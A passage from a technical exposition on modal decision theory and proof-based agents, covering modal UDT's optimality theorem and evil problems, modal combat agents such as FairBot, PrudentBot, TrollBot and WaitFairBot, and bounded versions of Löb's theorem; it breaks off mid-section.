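We can use the level method to calculate what modal UDT does in its own evil problem. This calculation and the others for modal UDT below follow from the definitions and do not come from the works named here.

PA proves that UDT gets the second-best outcome in this problem. So PA proves "if I take action 1, I get the best outcome" exactly when it proves that UDT does not take action 1. The algorithm therefore comes down to three steps:

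1. If PA proves that UDT takes action 2, take action 1.
2. Otherwise, if PA proves that UDT takes action 1, take action 2.
3. Otherwise, take action 1, which provably leads to the second-best outcome.

| Level | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PA proves that UDT takes action 2 | true | false | false | false |
| PA proves that UDT takes action 1 | true | true | false | false |
| UDT's action | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

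UDT actually takes action 1, so the evil problem gives the best outcome to agents that take action 2. Because of the 2 at level 1, neither PA nor PA+1 can prove which action UDT takes, but PA+2 can.

Modal UDT can also fail on problems not designed to defeat it. Suppose that action 1 leads to the best outcome if PA is consistent and action 2 leads to it if PA is inconsistent. At successive levels, UDT takes actions 1, 2, 1, 2, 2, and then always 2. It gets the second-best outcome because PA proves that action 2 leads to that outcome and doesn't prove that any action leads to a better one. If UDT searched in PA+1, it would immediately prove that action 1 leads to the best outcome.

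### The optimality theorem

In both failures, each action has a definite outcome, but PA cannot prove what it is. Fallenstein's theorem shows that this is the only thing that can go wrong in a provably extensional problem.

**Theorem.** For every provably extensional problem P, there is a true sentence φ such that modal UDT, searching for proofs in PA+φ, gets the best outcome that any agent can get in P.

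Here PA+φ is PA with φ as an extra axiom. Let cᵢ be the agent that always takes action i, and let f(i) be the outcome it actually gets. Let φ be the sentence "c₁ gets outcome f(1), c₂ gets outcome f(2), and so on for every action". φ is a variable-free modal formula, and it is true by the choice of f.

Let j be the best outcome among f(1), f(2) and so on, and let i be an action with f(i) = j. No agent can get a better outcome than j. Every agent takes some action k, so it acts like cₖ. Because P is extensional, the agent gets the same outcome as cₖ, which is f(k).

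Now let A be the list of formulas for UDT's actions in P when it searches in PA+φ. Aᵢ means that UDT takes action i, and Pⱼ(A) means that it gets outcome j. Then:

1. PA ⊢ Aᵢ → (A ↔ cᵢ), because UDT takes exactly one action.
2. PA ⊢ Aᵢ → (P(A) ↔ P(cᵢ)), from line 1, because P is provably extensional.
3. PA+φ ⊢ Pⱼ(cᵢ), because this is part of φ.
4. PA+φ ⊢ Aᵢ → Pⱼ(A), from lines 2 and 3.

Line 4 is the sentence "if I take action i, I get outcome j", so UDT's search stops at this sentence if it has not already stopped.

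Suppose UDT stops earlier, at a proof that some action i′ leads to an outcome j′. Since UDT goes through the outcomes from best to worst, j′ is at least as good as j. PA is sound and φ is true, so the sentence UDT proved is true. UDT takes action i′, which makes the "if" part of that sentence true, so UDT does get j′. No agent can get anything better than j, so j′ is j, and UDT gets the best possible outcome.

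The proof uses extensionality twice. To show that no agent beats j, we only need it to be *true* that agents with the same action get the same outcome. In line 2, PA has to *prove* this, because UDT is reasoning about itself and does not yet know its own action. Line 2 could fail if the universe predicted UDT instead of running it.

Fallenstein, Kenny Easwaran and Nate Soares first proved a version of the theorem for agents with bounded proof searches, during Easwaran's two-day visit to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. According to *Third-person counterfactuals*, the three chose to compare UDT with other agents because this seemed easier to analyze than comparing it with what UDT itself would have got from another action.

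### Which axioms UDT needs

The axiom φ in the theorem lists the answers, so UDT's success with it may seem unsurprising. Two refinements make the result more informative.

Paul Christiano suggested in a comment that UDT can match a rival theory T without knowing the outcome of every action, as long as its proof system can prove which action T takes in P and which outcome T gets.

*Improving the modal UDT optimality result* gives the proof. Suppose φ is true and PA+φ proves that T takes action i and gets outcome j. PA+φ then proves that T acts like cᵢ, so by provable extensionality it also proves that cᵢ gets outcome j. This is line 3 of the previous proof, and the rest is the same. UDT either takes action i and gets j, or has already found a proof that some action leads to an outcome at least as good.

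Fallenstein and Marcello Herreshoff, a coauthor of the 2014 paper, found the second refinement, which removes the need for a special axiom for each problem. The sentence φ is a true modal formula without variables, so some PA+n proves it. UDT can therefore use a strong enough consistency axiom in place of φ.

According to a comment on *Improving the modal UDT optimality result*, the theorem also holds for a version of UDT that "plays chicken". This version first checks whether PA proves that it will not take some action, and if so, takes that action. This prevents misleading proofs about actions the agent does not take.

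### Why the theorem and the evil problems are both true

With these refinements, the theorem is that for every provably extensional problem there is a number n₀ such that UDT gets the best outcome whenever it searches in PA+n with n ≥ n₀. No single n works for every such problem, because for each n, UDT searching in PA+n is a single modal decision theory and so has an evil problem of its own.

Let Pₙ be the evil problem for UDT searching in PA+n. The levels give these results for the first three:

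| UDT searches in | P₀ | P₁ | P₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| **PA** | second-best | second-best | second-best |
| **PA+1** | best | second-best | second-best |
| **PA+2** | best | best | second-best |

In general, UDT gets the best outcome in Pₙ exactly when it searches in a system stronger than PA+n. In each column, UDT therefore succeeds in every row past a certain point, but there is no row where it succeeds in every column.

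UDT takes action 1 in its own evil problem whichever of these systems it uses. So in P₀, P₁, P₂ and so on, action 2 leads to the best outcome and action 1 to the second-best. Each action in fact has the same outcome in all these problems as in a problem that simply rewards action 2, but UDT searching in PA succeeds in that problem and fails in the others. Provable extensionality guarantees that the outcome depends only on the action, but not that an agent can work out which outcome each action leads to.

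PA+1 is strong enough for UDT to succeed in P₀ even though it cannot prove which action the victim takes. Here are the two agents' actions in P₀:

| Level | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UDT searching in PA | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| UDT searching in PA+1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

At every level where the second agent takes action 2, the first takes action 1. So PA+1 proves "if I take action 2, I get the best outcome", and this is all that UDT looks for.

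UDT cannot avoid the problem by searching in every PA+n at once. The formula for this search would need boxes nested to unlimited depth, so UDT would no longer be a modal decision theory. A universe able to run such an agent could still reward every agent that acts differently from it.

### Whether the victim has chosen badly

In an evil problem, some other agent does better than the victim. Whether this counts against the victim's theory depends on why.

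Christiano argued that evil problems exploit a difference in computing power. The winning agent in Problem 1 has to work out what the simulated agent will do before it can see that it should take both boxes, so it has to think longer than the simulated agent. An agent with eleven years to think can beat one with ten. If we told the losing agent what its rival does and gets, it could do just as well, so the rival seems to have more information rather than a better theory.

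The refined theorem supports part of this argument. UDT can lose to another theory in a provably extensional problem only if UDT's proof system cannot prove both what that theory does and what it gets. In P₀, the theory that always takes action 2 gets the best outcome. PA can easily prove which action this theory takes, but not which outcome it gets. If PA could prove both, UDT would do equally well, and P₀ could not be its evil problem. But the winning theory computes nothing, and its fixed choice of action 2 would be wrong in a problem that rewards action 1.

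Christiano noticed that giving the targeted agent more information does not solve the problem, because Omega can give the simulated agent the same information. Suppose Omega tells a UDT agent that a causal decision theory (CDT) agent will take both boxes, and fills box B only if a simulated UDT agent, told the same thing, takes only box B. The real UDT agent still makes the same choice as the simulated one, so it should take only box B and get $1 million, while the CDT agent still gets $1,001,000. In the modal version, the extra information is an extra axiom, and UDT with that axiom is a new decision theory with its own evil problem.

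A random choice can help if the universe cannot see the agent's random numbers. But in drnickbone's Problem 2, Omega uses only the agent's probabilities. You may take one of ten numbered boxes. Omega has calculated how likely a TDT agent is to take each box and has put $1 million in the least likely one, or the lowest-numbered of these if there is a tie.

A TDT agent does best by choosing every box with the same probability. The money is then in box 1, and the agent wins with probability 10%. Every other agent can work this out and take box 1. Adding more boxes can make TDT's chance of winning as small as we like. Every theory has an evil problem of this kind, in which its chance of winning is at most 1/N with N boxes.

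We can also compare what an agent got with what *that agent* would have got by acting differently. In Problem 1, a TDT agent that took both boxes would get $1,000, because the simulated agent would have taken both too. By this comparison, the TDT agent was right to take only box B.

*Third-person counterfactuals* makes this comparison precise for modal agents. Action i *leads to* outcome j if PA proves "if the agent takes action i, it gets outcome j" and does not prove that the agent avoids action i. The second condition rules out statements that are true only because their "if" part is provably false. If every action leads to some outcome in this sense, modal UDT takes an action that leads to the best available outcome.

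UDT passes this test in its evil problem P₀. PA proves that UDT gets the second-best outcome and does not prove that UDT avoids either action, so both actions lead to the second-best outcome. However, the test depends on what PA can prove about the agent, and *Third-person counterfactuals* warns that in some universes the test gives an answer that seems intuitively wrong.

Another commenter on drnickbone's post describes a case in which the two comparisons give different results even though Omega does not single out one theory. Omega flips a coin to decide whether to simulate a CDT agent or a TDT agent, and fills box B if the simulated agent takes only that box. CDT agents take both boxes and TDT agents take only box B, so box B is full half the time. On average, a CDT agent gets $501,000 and a TDT agent gets $500,000.

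The TDT agent could not do better by copying CDT, since box B would then always be empty and both would get $1,000. If CDT agents took only box B, the box would always be full and they would get $1 million. By taking both boxes, they get $499,000 less than that, though still $1,000 more than the TDT agent.

Skalse discusses a similar defence of XDT, that it may be right to recommend the visible $1,000 because if it recommended the opaque box, that box would be empty and XDT agents would get nothing. But an agent that follows another theory and takes the opaque box with $2,000 in it doesn't seem to be making a mistake either. The right choice would then depend on which theory the agent already follows, and Skalse suspects this amounts to saying that the two agents face different problems.

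An agent that follows XDT and an agent that follows another theory arguably face different problems, even when the boxes and the rules are the same. An agent that knows it follows XDT can work out its own choice, so it assigns different probabilities to what it would find after each choice than the other agent does. Skalse notes that if agents must have the same beliefs to face the same problem, some versions of Newcomb's problem cannot be used to compare theories. In those versions, an agent that can predict its own choice can also infer what is in the box, so agents following different theories would begin with different beliefs.

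## The best play against modal opponents

Modal UDT's optimality result does not cover opponents such as FairBot, PrudentBot and TrollBot, which are not provably extensional. They count as fair only under the looser 2014 definition, which still excludes opponents like E that single out one exact program.

Barasz and colleagues found that, even without such code-readers, no modal agent does at least as well as every other against every modal opponent. One obstacle they describe is JustBot, which a code-reading program can exploit but a modal agent cannot. The other obstacles arise even when no agent reads code.

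### An opponent for every difference

**Separation theorem.** Suppose two modal agents X and Y make different moves against some modal agent W. Then there is a modal agent Z that cooperates with X and defects against Y.

Barasz and colleagues state this without proof, but it can be proved using the levels. Here □ⁿ means n boxes in a row, so PA+n is PA with the extra axiom ¬□ⁿ⊥.

1. X's move against W is equivalent to a modal formula without variables, and so is Y's. Each formula keeps its real truth value from some level on. Choose n large enough for both, so that PA+n proves what X does to W and what Y does to W.
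2. Suppose X cooperates with W and Y defects. Let Z cooperate with an opponent if PA+n proves that the opponent cooperates with W. Then Z cooperates with X. PA+n proves only true statements if PA is sound, so it doesn't prove that Y cooperates with W, and Z defects against Y.
3. Suppose instead that X defects against W and Y cooperates. Let Z cooperate if PA+n proves that the opponent *defects* against W. Again Z cooperates with X and defects against Y.

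If q means that the opponent cooperates with W, Z's formula is □(¬□ⁿ⊥ → q) in line 2 and □(¬□ⁿ⊥ → ¬q) in line 3. Both are fully modalized and refer only to W, so Z is a modal agent.

X scores at least 2 against Z, and Y scores at most 1. Exchanging X and Y in the theorem gives another modal agent against which Y scores at least 2 and X at most 1. So if two modal agents ever act differently against a modal opponent, each scores lower than the other against some modal opponent.

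Arbital's *Modal combat*, an encyclopedia article on these agents, claims that PrudentBot "dominates" FairBot. We can use the theorem to construct a counterexample. FairBot cooperates with CooperateBot and PrudentBot does not, so W can be CooperateBot. Z is then J, the variant of JustBot that cooperates with X if PA proves that X cooperates with CooperateBot. FairBot and J cooperate with each other and score 2 each, while PrudentBot and J defect against each other and score 1 each.

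We can extend the theorem to some agents that never actually act differently, such as CooperateBot and ConsistencyBot, which differ only at level 0. FairBot cooperates with CooperateBot but not with ConsistencyBot. An agent with the formula □(□⊥ → ¬q), where q means that the opponent cooperates with DefectBot, does the reverse. Since □⊥ is true only at level 0, this agent in effect checks whether the opponent defects against DefectBot there.

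The same method works at any level, because □ⁿ⁺¹⊥ ∧ ¬□ⁿ⊥ is true only at level n. If X's and Y's moves against W differ at level n, the formula □((□ⁿ⁺¹⊥ ∧ ¬□ⁿ⊥) → q), or the same formula with ¬q in place of q, gives an agent that cooperates with X and defects against Y. So if every modal opponent treats two modal agents alike, PA proves that the two act alike against every modal agent. The converse holds by the substitution lemma.

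### TrollBot

TrollBot is the agent we get from the theorem by choosing DefectBot as W. It cooperates with X if PA proves that X cooperates with DefectBot. We can calculate its match with PrudentBot from PrudentBot's action against DefectBot:

| Level | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PrudentBot against DefectBot | C | D | D | D | D |
| TrollBot against PrudentBot | C | C | D | D | D |
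| PrudentBot against TrollBot | C | C | C | D | D |

TrollBot cooperates at a level if PrudentBot cooperates with DefectBot at every lower level. TrollBot defects against DefectBot at every level from 1 on, so it passes PrudentBot's DefectBot test. PrudentBot therefore cooperates at a level if TrollBot cooperates at every lower level. In reality both defect and score 1. TrollBot also defects against itself because it, like PrudentBot, defects against DefectBot.

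To get more than 1 from TrollBot, an agent has to cooperate with DefectBot and score 0 in that match. CooperateBot does this, and so does an agent G that cooperates with an opponent if PA proves that the opponent defects against CooperateBot. DefectBot defects against CooperateBot but TrollBot doesn't, so G cooperates with DefectBot and exploits TrollBot.

| | Score against DefectBot | Score against TrollBot | Total |
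|---|---|---|---|
| **PrudentBot** | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| **CooperateBot** | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| **G** | 0 | 3 | 3 |

In a tournament with one DefectBot and one TrollBot, G beats PrudentBot by a point. With ten DefectBots and one TrollBot, PrudentBot gets 11 points and G gets 3.

According to Arbital, we would want an ideal player to never cooperate with an opponent that defects, to reach mutual cooperation wherever possible, and to exploit its opponent wherever possible. TrollBot shows that the first two goals conflict. An unexploitable agent must defect against DefectBot, and TrollBot then defects against that agent. CooperateBot, which anyone can exploit, does reach mutual cooperation with TrollBot.

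### A ladder of tit-for-tat players

TrollBot's rule is perverse, but an agent that rewards ordinary cooperation can cause similar trouble. A comment on LaVictoire's post announcing the 2014 paper describes a ladder of opponents. Rung 0 is CooperateBot. Each higher rung simulates its opponent playing against the rung below and copies the opponent's move. In modal form, rung N cooperates if PA proves that its opponent cooperates with rung N − 1, so rung 1 is J.

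On any rung, defecting earns one point more than cooperating, because the opponent's move there depends only on what the player does one rung lower. An agent that therefore defects on every rung scores 3 on rung 0 and 1 on each of the others.

| | Rung 0 | Rung 1 | Rung 2 | Rung 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **PrudentBot** | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **FairBot** | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| **PrudentBot's DefectBot test alone** | 3 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

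The agent in the last row cooperates with every opponent that provably (in PA+1) defects against DefectBot. It exploits CooperateBot, loses a point by cooperating with rung 1, which defects, and reaches mutual cooperation with every higher rung. But it also cooperates with DefectBot, so it is exploitable.

An unexploitable agent can't recover in this way. Once it defects on one rung, the next rung defects against it, so it has to defect there too, and so on up the ladder. It can either exploit CooperateBot or have mutual cooperation on the higher rungs. PrudentBot does the first and FairBot the second, and FairBot's total is higher when there are three or more rungs.

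### WaitFairBot

TrollBot and the higher rungs of the ladder base their moves on how an agent plays in another match. drnickbone's *Problematic Problems for TDT* allows only the agent's choices in the present problem to count, so by that standard these opponents are unfair. Opponents of rank 0 cannot take other matches into account, so we might look for an agent that is best against all of them.

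Barasz and colleagues describe a family of rank-0 agents, one for each number K, called WaitFairBot. The K-th agent has the formula

¬□ᴷ⁺¹⊥ ∧ □(¬□ᴷ⊥ → p).

WaitFairBot cooperates if PA+K is consistent and proves that the opponent cooperates with WaitFairBot. PA+K is in fact consistent, so WaitFairBot cooperates exactly when the proof exists, like a FairBot that searches in PA+K. But the consistency condition is false at levels 0 to K, so at these levels WaitFairBot defects against everyone and is indistinguishable from DefectBot.

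**Theorem.** Let X be a modal agent that defects against DefectBot. For all sufficiently large K, X does not reach mutual cooperation with the K-th WaitFairBot.

Barasz and colleagues only sketch a proof, because the full one grew too long. We can give a short proof here because we already have the level method.

1. X defects against DefectBot, so there is a number n such that X does so at every level from n on. Let K be at least n.
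2. X's formula is fully modalized, so X's move at any level depends only on what its opponent does at lower levels. At levels 0 to K, WaitFairBot acts like DefectBot toward X and toward every third party that X's formula mentions. So at these levels X makes the same moves against WaitFairBot as against DefectBot.
3. In particular, X defects against WaitFairBot at level K.
4. At any level above K, WaitFairBot cooperates only if X cooperates at every level from K up to the one just below. By line 3, X does not, so WaitFairBot defects there too.

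WaitFairBot therefore defects against X at every level, and X scores at most 1. CooperateBot scores 2 against every WaitFairBot but 0 against DefectBot. No modal agent can both defect against DefectBot and achieve mutual cooperation with every WaitFairBot.

For any one K, however, there is an unexploitable agent that cooperates with the K-th WaitFairBot. Here are two FairBots playing the agent with K = 1:

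| Level | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **FairBot searching in PA** | C | D | D | D |
| WaitFairBot's reply | D | D | D | D |
| **FairBot searching in PA+2** | C | C | C | C |
| WaitFairBot's reply | D | D | C | C |

A FairBot that searches for proofs in PA+2 ignores what happens at levels 0 and 1, so it still cooperates when WaitFairBot starts cooperating. In general, FairBot cooperates with the K-th WaitFairBot if and only if it searches in a system stronger than PA+K. PrudentBot and the original FairBot fail against all of the WaitFairBots. Any two WaitFairBots defect against each other, whatever their values of K, because neither cooperates until it can prove that the other does.

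WaitFairBot cooperates only with agents that cooperate with it, and its choice doesn't depend on any other match, so it is not a troll. Agents that fail against it do so because their proof systems are too weak, much as modal UDT searching in PA fails on its evil problem.

### Two universes that no modal theory can win

LaVictoire found two simple universes that defeat every modal decision theory, however strong its axioms. In each universe, an agent chooses between two actions, written a and ¬a, and the outcome is either good or bad.

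- In universe 1, the outcome is good if PA proves a.
- In universe 2, the outcome is good if PA proves ¬a.

An agent that always takes the first action gets the good outcome in universe 1, and one that always takes the second gets it in universe 2, but no modal decision theory gets it in both.

At level 0, every formula that begins with a □ is true. A decision theory's formula is fully modalized, so its value at level 0 doesn't depend on the universe it is given, and the theory takes the same action in both. PA proves a sentence only if it is true at every level, so the theory can't win in both universes, because it would have to take the first action at level 0 to win in universe 1 and the second to win in universe 2.

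Adding axioms to the theory changes nothing, because a search for proofs in PA+n is still a formula with every variable inside a □. By contrast, modal UDT can solve any single provably extensional problem if its proof system is strong enough. The universes here predict the agent instead of running it, so the agent's move at level 0 affects its outcome even though level 0 is not the real situation.

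The same argument applies in the Prisoner's Dilemma. FairBot, which cooperates if PA proves that you cooperate with it, takes the place of universe 1. For universe 2, let N be the agent with formula □¬p, which cooperates if PA proves that you defect against it. The highest possible score is 2 against FairBot, by provably cooperating, and 3 against N, by provably defecting.

| | Score against FairBot | Score against N |
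|---|---|---|
| **DefectBot** | 1 | 3 |
| **CooperateBot** | 2 | 0 |
| **FairBot** | 2 | 1 |
| **PrudentBot** | 2 | 1 |
| **Best possible** | 2 | 3 |

No modal agent of any rank can match the bottom row, because it would have to cooperate at level 0 against FairBot and defect at level 0 against N. Since both opponents have rank 0, no modal agent is best against all modal opponents of rank 0, even if it can consult third parties.

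A program that reads its opponent's code avoids this problem. If it cooperates with FairBot's exact code and defects against everything else, PA can prove both moves, and the program scores 2 and 3.

### Agents that are good enough

Barasz and colleagues suggest that PrudentBot may be "good enough" against the modal agents one is likely to meet. They reason that some agents, such as CooperateBot and DefectBot, do not base their moves on predictions, that others, such as FairBot and PrudentBot, do so in a meaningful way, and that one should not expect a TrollBot or a JustBot to arise naturally. They ask whether this reasoning can be formalized elegantly but don't offer a way to do it.

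One way to define the best agent is to fix a list of opponents and add up each agent's scores against them. For any finite list of modal opponents, some modal agent has the highest total, because there are only finitely many possible totals. But the best agent then depends on the list, as the example with ten DefectBots shows, and someone would have to justify the list. Leaving out WaitFairBot and the tit-for-tat ladder is also harder to justify than leaving out TrollBot, because nobody would write TrollBot in order to win, whereas copying what a player did to somebody else is a fairly natural way to reward cooperation.

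Others have tried to improve PrudentBot itself. The test against DefectBot seems arbitrary, and two comments on *Payorian cooperation is easy with Kripke frames* propose agents that do without it. One of them, which its inventor calls a Payorian PrudentBot, cooperates if PA proves both of these statements:

- If it is provable that I cooperate, my opponent cooperates.
- If it is provable that I defect, my opponent defects.

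Its inventor later found that the new agent defects against FairBot, which seemed to be a fatal flaw. PA cannot prove the second statement in that match because it can never prove that no proof of cooperation exists.

No repair can work if the agent's formula still mentions only its own move and its opponent's, both inside boxes, because such an agent has rank 0. By Theorem 4.10 of Barasz and colleagues, a rank-0 agent that achieves mutual cooperation with FairBot also cooperates with CooperateBot. The theorem also counts against the other proposal, SharkBot, whose inventor expected it to cooperate with FairBot and exploit CooperateBot.

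*Is there only one FairBot?* instead considers whether a few desirable properties determine a single agent, and conjectures that FairBot is the only rank-0 agent that is unexploitable and cooperates with itself. A comment reports that this is true for formulas without nested boxes. Up to equivalence, the unexploitable agents with such formulas are ⊥, □⊥, □p ∧ ¬□⊥ (WaitFairBot with K = 0) and □p (FairBot), and only FairBot cooperates with itself. The conjecture fails with nested boxes, since □□p has both properties and is not equivalent to FairBot.

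### Equilibrium instead of optimality

A less demanding standard is whether programs are good replies to each other. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) considers four programs designed on quite different principles, including a version of PrudentBot. Some search for proofs and one simulates its opponent. Any two of the four cooperate, and no program can do better than mutual cooperation against any of them, so each is a best response to itself and to the others. PrudentBot is therefore a sound choice if your opponent submits one of the four, but this result doesn't show what to submit against TrollBot.

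*Modal combat for games other than the prisoner's dilemma* examines how far such equilibria extend. It begins with the *strong Nash equilibrium*, in which no group of players can gain by switching together. The ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma has none, because two defectors would both gain by cooperating. If the players submit modal agents instead, FairBot against PrudentBot is a strong Nash equilibrium.

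The criterion fails in other games. In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails, and player 1 wins if the coins match and player 2 wins if they differ. For any finite set of modal agents that one player might submit, the other player has a modal agent that beats them all. At each level, this agent makes the move that beats its opponent's move one level below. Every modal agent's move stays the same from some level on, so this agent wins from the next level on. To keep its formula finite, we let it stop adjusting after a level by which the moves of every agent in the set have stopped changing.

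A player who chooses a modal agent at random can still be beaten. There are only countably many modal agents, so any random choice almost always falls within some finite set, and the other player can win with a probability as close to 1 as they like. Since each player could do this to the other, the game has no Nash equilibrium. If modal agents may randomize their moves, every such game has a Nash equilibrium, but it may not be good for the players.

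The post's example is a Prisoner's Dilemma in which a lone defector gets 10 instead of 3. Two PrudentBots are still in equilibrium and get 2 each. If chance decided which player exploits the other, each would get 5 on average. An equilibrium can achieve this, but only with agents of unlimited rank. With randomizing agents of limited rank, no equilibrium is *Pareto optimal*, meaning that some other arrangement would always make one player better off without hurting the other.

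Barasz and colleagues also suggested leaving the modal framework by allowing agents to reason about all other agents at once. For example, an agent might cooperate if it can prove both that its opponent cooperates with it and that its opponent is unexploitable. Such an agent could defect against JustBot, which no modal agent can tell apart from FairBot. They list the study of such agents as an open problem, along with whether modal agents have any natural definition of optimality that is neither trivial nor empty.

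LaVictoire has since become more pessimistic. In a comment on Arbital's article, he writes that the evidence "points away from there being any deeply useful form of optimality" in modal combat. He now sees modal agents as useful for illustrating a few basic ideas in decision theory, and does most of his work on the subject with *logical inductors*. A comment on *Modal combat for games other than the prisoner's dilemma* also calls modal combat "increasingly deprecated".

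Levine describes a logical inductor as a method that gives every sentence of arithmetic a price, like a stock's, and revises the prices as more theorems become known. No efficient trader who risks a limited amount can make unlimited profit from these prices. An agent could use the price of "my opponent cooperates" as its confidence in that sentence before any proof is available, whereas a modal agent can respond only to whether a proof exists. In a survey from September 2026, Levine gives the open problem for programs that cooperate by proof as how long their proofs have to be, and no longer asks which agent is best.

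## Opponents with bounded proof searches and opponents that simulate

FairBot, PrudentBot and TrollBot search through infinitely many proofs, so no computer can run them as defined so far. A real program can instead search only proofs up to some length, or run its opponent's code.

For programs that always halt, provable and actual behavior are the same, because PA can prove the result of any computation that finishes. So if two such programs make the same move against every opponent, PA proves that they do in each match, and they are behaviorally equivalent. Only the length of the proofs can then make a difference. ConsistencyBot separated provable from actual behavior, but a program following its rule would have to check every proof in PA before it moved.

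### A FairBot that stops searching

Andrew Critch defined a bounded FairBot in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016). FairBotₖ searches for a proof, at most k + G(n) symbols long, that its opponent cooperates with it, where n is the length of the opponent's code and G is an increasing function. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. Duclaux and colleagues use a version with a fixed limit of k symbols, which they call DupocBot, for "Defect Unless Proof of Cooperation".

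Löb's theorem guarantees that a proof exists, but not that it is short enough for FairBotₖ to find. Critch's bounded theorem is about a formula φ(k) that depends on the proof-length limit k. Let □ₖφ mean that φ has a proof of at most k symbols.

**Bounded Löb theorem.** Suppose that, for some number k₁, PA proves "for every k > k₁, □ₖφ(k) → φ(k)". Then there is a number k₂ such that φ(k) has a proof of at most k symbols for every k > k₂.

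To apply this to two copies of FairBotₖ, let φ(k) be the sentence that FairBotₖ cooperates with itself. If this sentence has a proof of at most k symbols, FairBotₖ finds it and cooperates, so the sentence is true. PA can prove this implication for all k at once. The two copies therefore cooperate whenever k > k₂.

The theorem requires more of a proof system than Löb's three conditions do. The system must be able to write the number k in about log k symbols and to verify its own proofs with short proofs. Critch assumed that if a sentence has a proof of n symbols, the system can prove that it does in a number of symbols proportional to n. Duclaux and colleagues proved a weaker bound for their version of PA, a polynomial of degree 16, and showed that it is enough. The argument only involves checking proofs whose length is a power of log k, and for large k even the sixteenth power of such a length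 is far below k.

*A Parametric, Resource-Bounded Generalization of Löb's Theorem* (Critch 2019), the journal version, gives both the bounded theorem and a result about cooperation between differently written programs. Suppose Aₘ and Bₙ each cooperate whenever a proof within their own limits shows that the opponent cooperates. Then there is a threshold r such that they cooperate with each other whenever m and n are both greater than r.

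The function G matters when m is astronomically larger than n, because the code of Aₘ, which contains the number m, can then be longer than n symbols. Without G, Bₙ could not even write down the sentence it has to prove.

Nobody has calculated the threshold. Levine proposes starting with two specific programs in a weak proof system and tabulating the smallest k at which they cooperate. He adds that an explicit threshold would require a "repaired" version of Critch's cooperation argument. In 2021, Barasz and colleagues added a note to the listing of their 2014 paper saying that bounded versions of its results had yet to be proved.

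### Padding and the length of proofs

A FairBotₖ with a large enough fixed limit k cooperates with CooperateBot. But it defects if CooperateBot's code is padded with the redundant clause "and 0 = 0", repeated until the code is longer than k symbols. The sentence "this program cooperates with FairBotₖ" contains the program's code, and a proof is at least as long as the sentence it proves, so no proof fits within the limit.

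| Opponent | FairBotₖ's move | FairBotₖ's score | Opponent's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| **CooperateBot** | C | 2 | 2 |
| **padded CooperateBot** | D | 3 | 0 |

Letting proofs describe the padded program briefly, for example as "CooperateBot with a million redundant clauses", helps only in some cases. There are only finitely many proofs of at most k symbols, and each ends in a single sentence, so FairBotₖ can cooperate with only finitely many programs, but CooperateBot has infinitely many variants.

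PA proves that all these variants act alike, and it also proves each of FairBotₖ's moves, since the search is finite. So FairBotₖ is not behavioral, although the unbounded FairBot is. FairBotₖ also defects against a copy of itself that contains a long enough comment. PA then has no proof that FairBotₖ cooperates with the copy, so the copy defects too, and each scores 1 instead of 2. CliqueBot has the same weakness, but a comment of any length is enough to trigger it.

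Letting the limit grow with the length of the opponent's code solves the problem of redundant clauses, because it leaves room for the proof steps that remove them. But for any computable limit, some programs equivalent to CooperateBot will still need longer proofs.

For each sentence S of arithmetic, let X_S be a program that ignores its opponent, searches for a PA proof of S, and cooperates when it finds one. Suppose that FairBotₖ's limit were always large enough to find a proof of cooperation if there is one. Then:

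1. If S is provable, X_S finds the proof and cooperates. PA can prove this, so FairBotₖ cooperates with X_S.
2. If S is not provable, X_S runs forever. PA is sound, so it does not prove that X_S cooperates, and FairBotₖ defects.
3. FairBotₖ always halts, so we could find out whether any sentence is provable by matching FairBotₖ against X_S. No program can do this.

So the limit is too small for some provable S. For such an S, X_S halts and cooperates with everyone, like CooperateBot, but FairBotₖ defects against it.

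Any program that halts on all code either ignores its opponent or sometimes treats behaviorally equivalent opponents differently, whether or not it searches for proofs. We saw earlier that if an agent N does not ignore its opponents, some agent Z acts exactly like another agent but gets a different move from N. If N is a program that halts on all code, Z can be a program too, and PA can prove how Z acts, because N's run on Z is finite.

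The 2014 definition therefore excludes every bounded FairBot that cooperates with anyone, but it does not measure how sensitive an agent is to its opponent's code. Renaming a variable turns CliqueBot's cooperation into defection but will rarely affect FairBotₖ. Suppose a short proof shows that X and X′ make the same move against FairBotₖ. If FairBotₖ finds a proof that X cooperates, and the two proofs together fit within its limit, they show that X′ cooperates too. A rewritten program can lose FairBotₖ's cooperation only if the new version's behavior takes longer to prove.

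Programmers whose agents face FairBotₖ thus have an incentive to write code that is easy to reason about. Critch, Dennis and Russell see this as an advantage of agents like FairBotₖ, which can encourage both cooperation and "legibility" without being exploitable.

*Some constructions for proof based cooperation without loeb*, a post on the Alignment Forum, shows how much legible behavior simplifies the logic. Let A be the sentence that the first player cooperates, and B the sentence that the second player cooperates. The first player cooperates if PA proves A → B, and the second cooperates if PA proves A.

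1. PA ⊢ A → □A. The first player cooperates only if a certain proof exists, and whenever one exists, PA can verify it.
2. PA ⊢ □A → B, by the second player's rule.
3. PA ⊢ A → B, from lines 1 and 2.
4. PA ⊢ A, because line 3 is what the first player needs to prove. So PA ⊢ B as well.

This argument does not use Löb's theorem. But line 1 would fail if the first player might also cooperate for some reason that does not produce a proof, which the post calls cooperating for "illegible reasons".

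### Proving that a search has failed

Presenting the proof that a search found is enough to show that the search succeeded. Showing that a search failed can take much longer, as Duclaux and colleagues demonstrate with a program called AntiBot. AntiBot looks for a proof of at most k symbols that AntiBot defects against itself. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise.

If PA had a proof of at most k symbols that AntiBot defects against itself, AntiBot would cooperate and PA would have proved a falsehood. So there is no such proof, and AntiBot defects. PA can still prove that AntiBot defects against itself by checking every proof of at most k symbols, but the resulting proof is longer than k symbols.

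PrudentBot has to prove that its opponent defects against DefectBot. FairBotₖ defects against DefectBot because its proof search fails. The original PrudentBot looks for its proof of defection in PA+1, a stronger system than PA. Duclaux and colleagues observe that a bounded program has no stronger system to move to and can only use a larger limit on its proof search.

In their bounded PrudentBot, both tests have the same limit k as the opponent's search. The results for large k then depend on whether PrudentBot's DefectBot test can find its proof in time:

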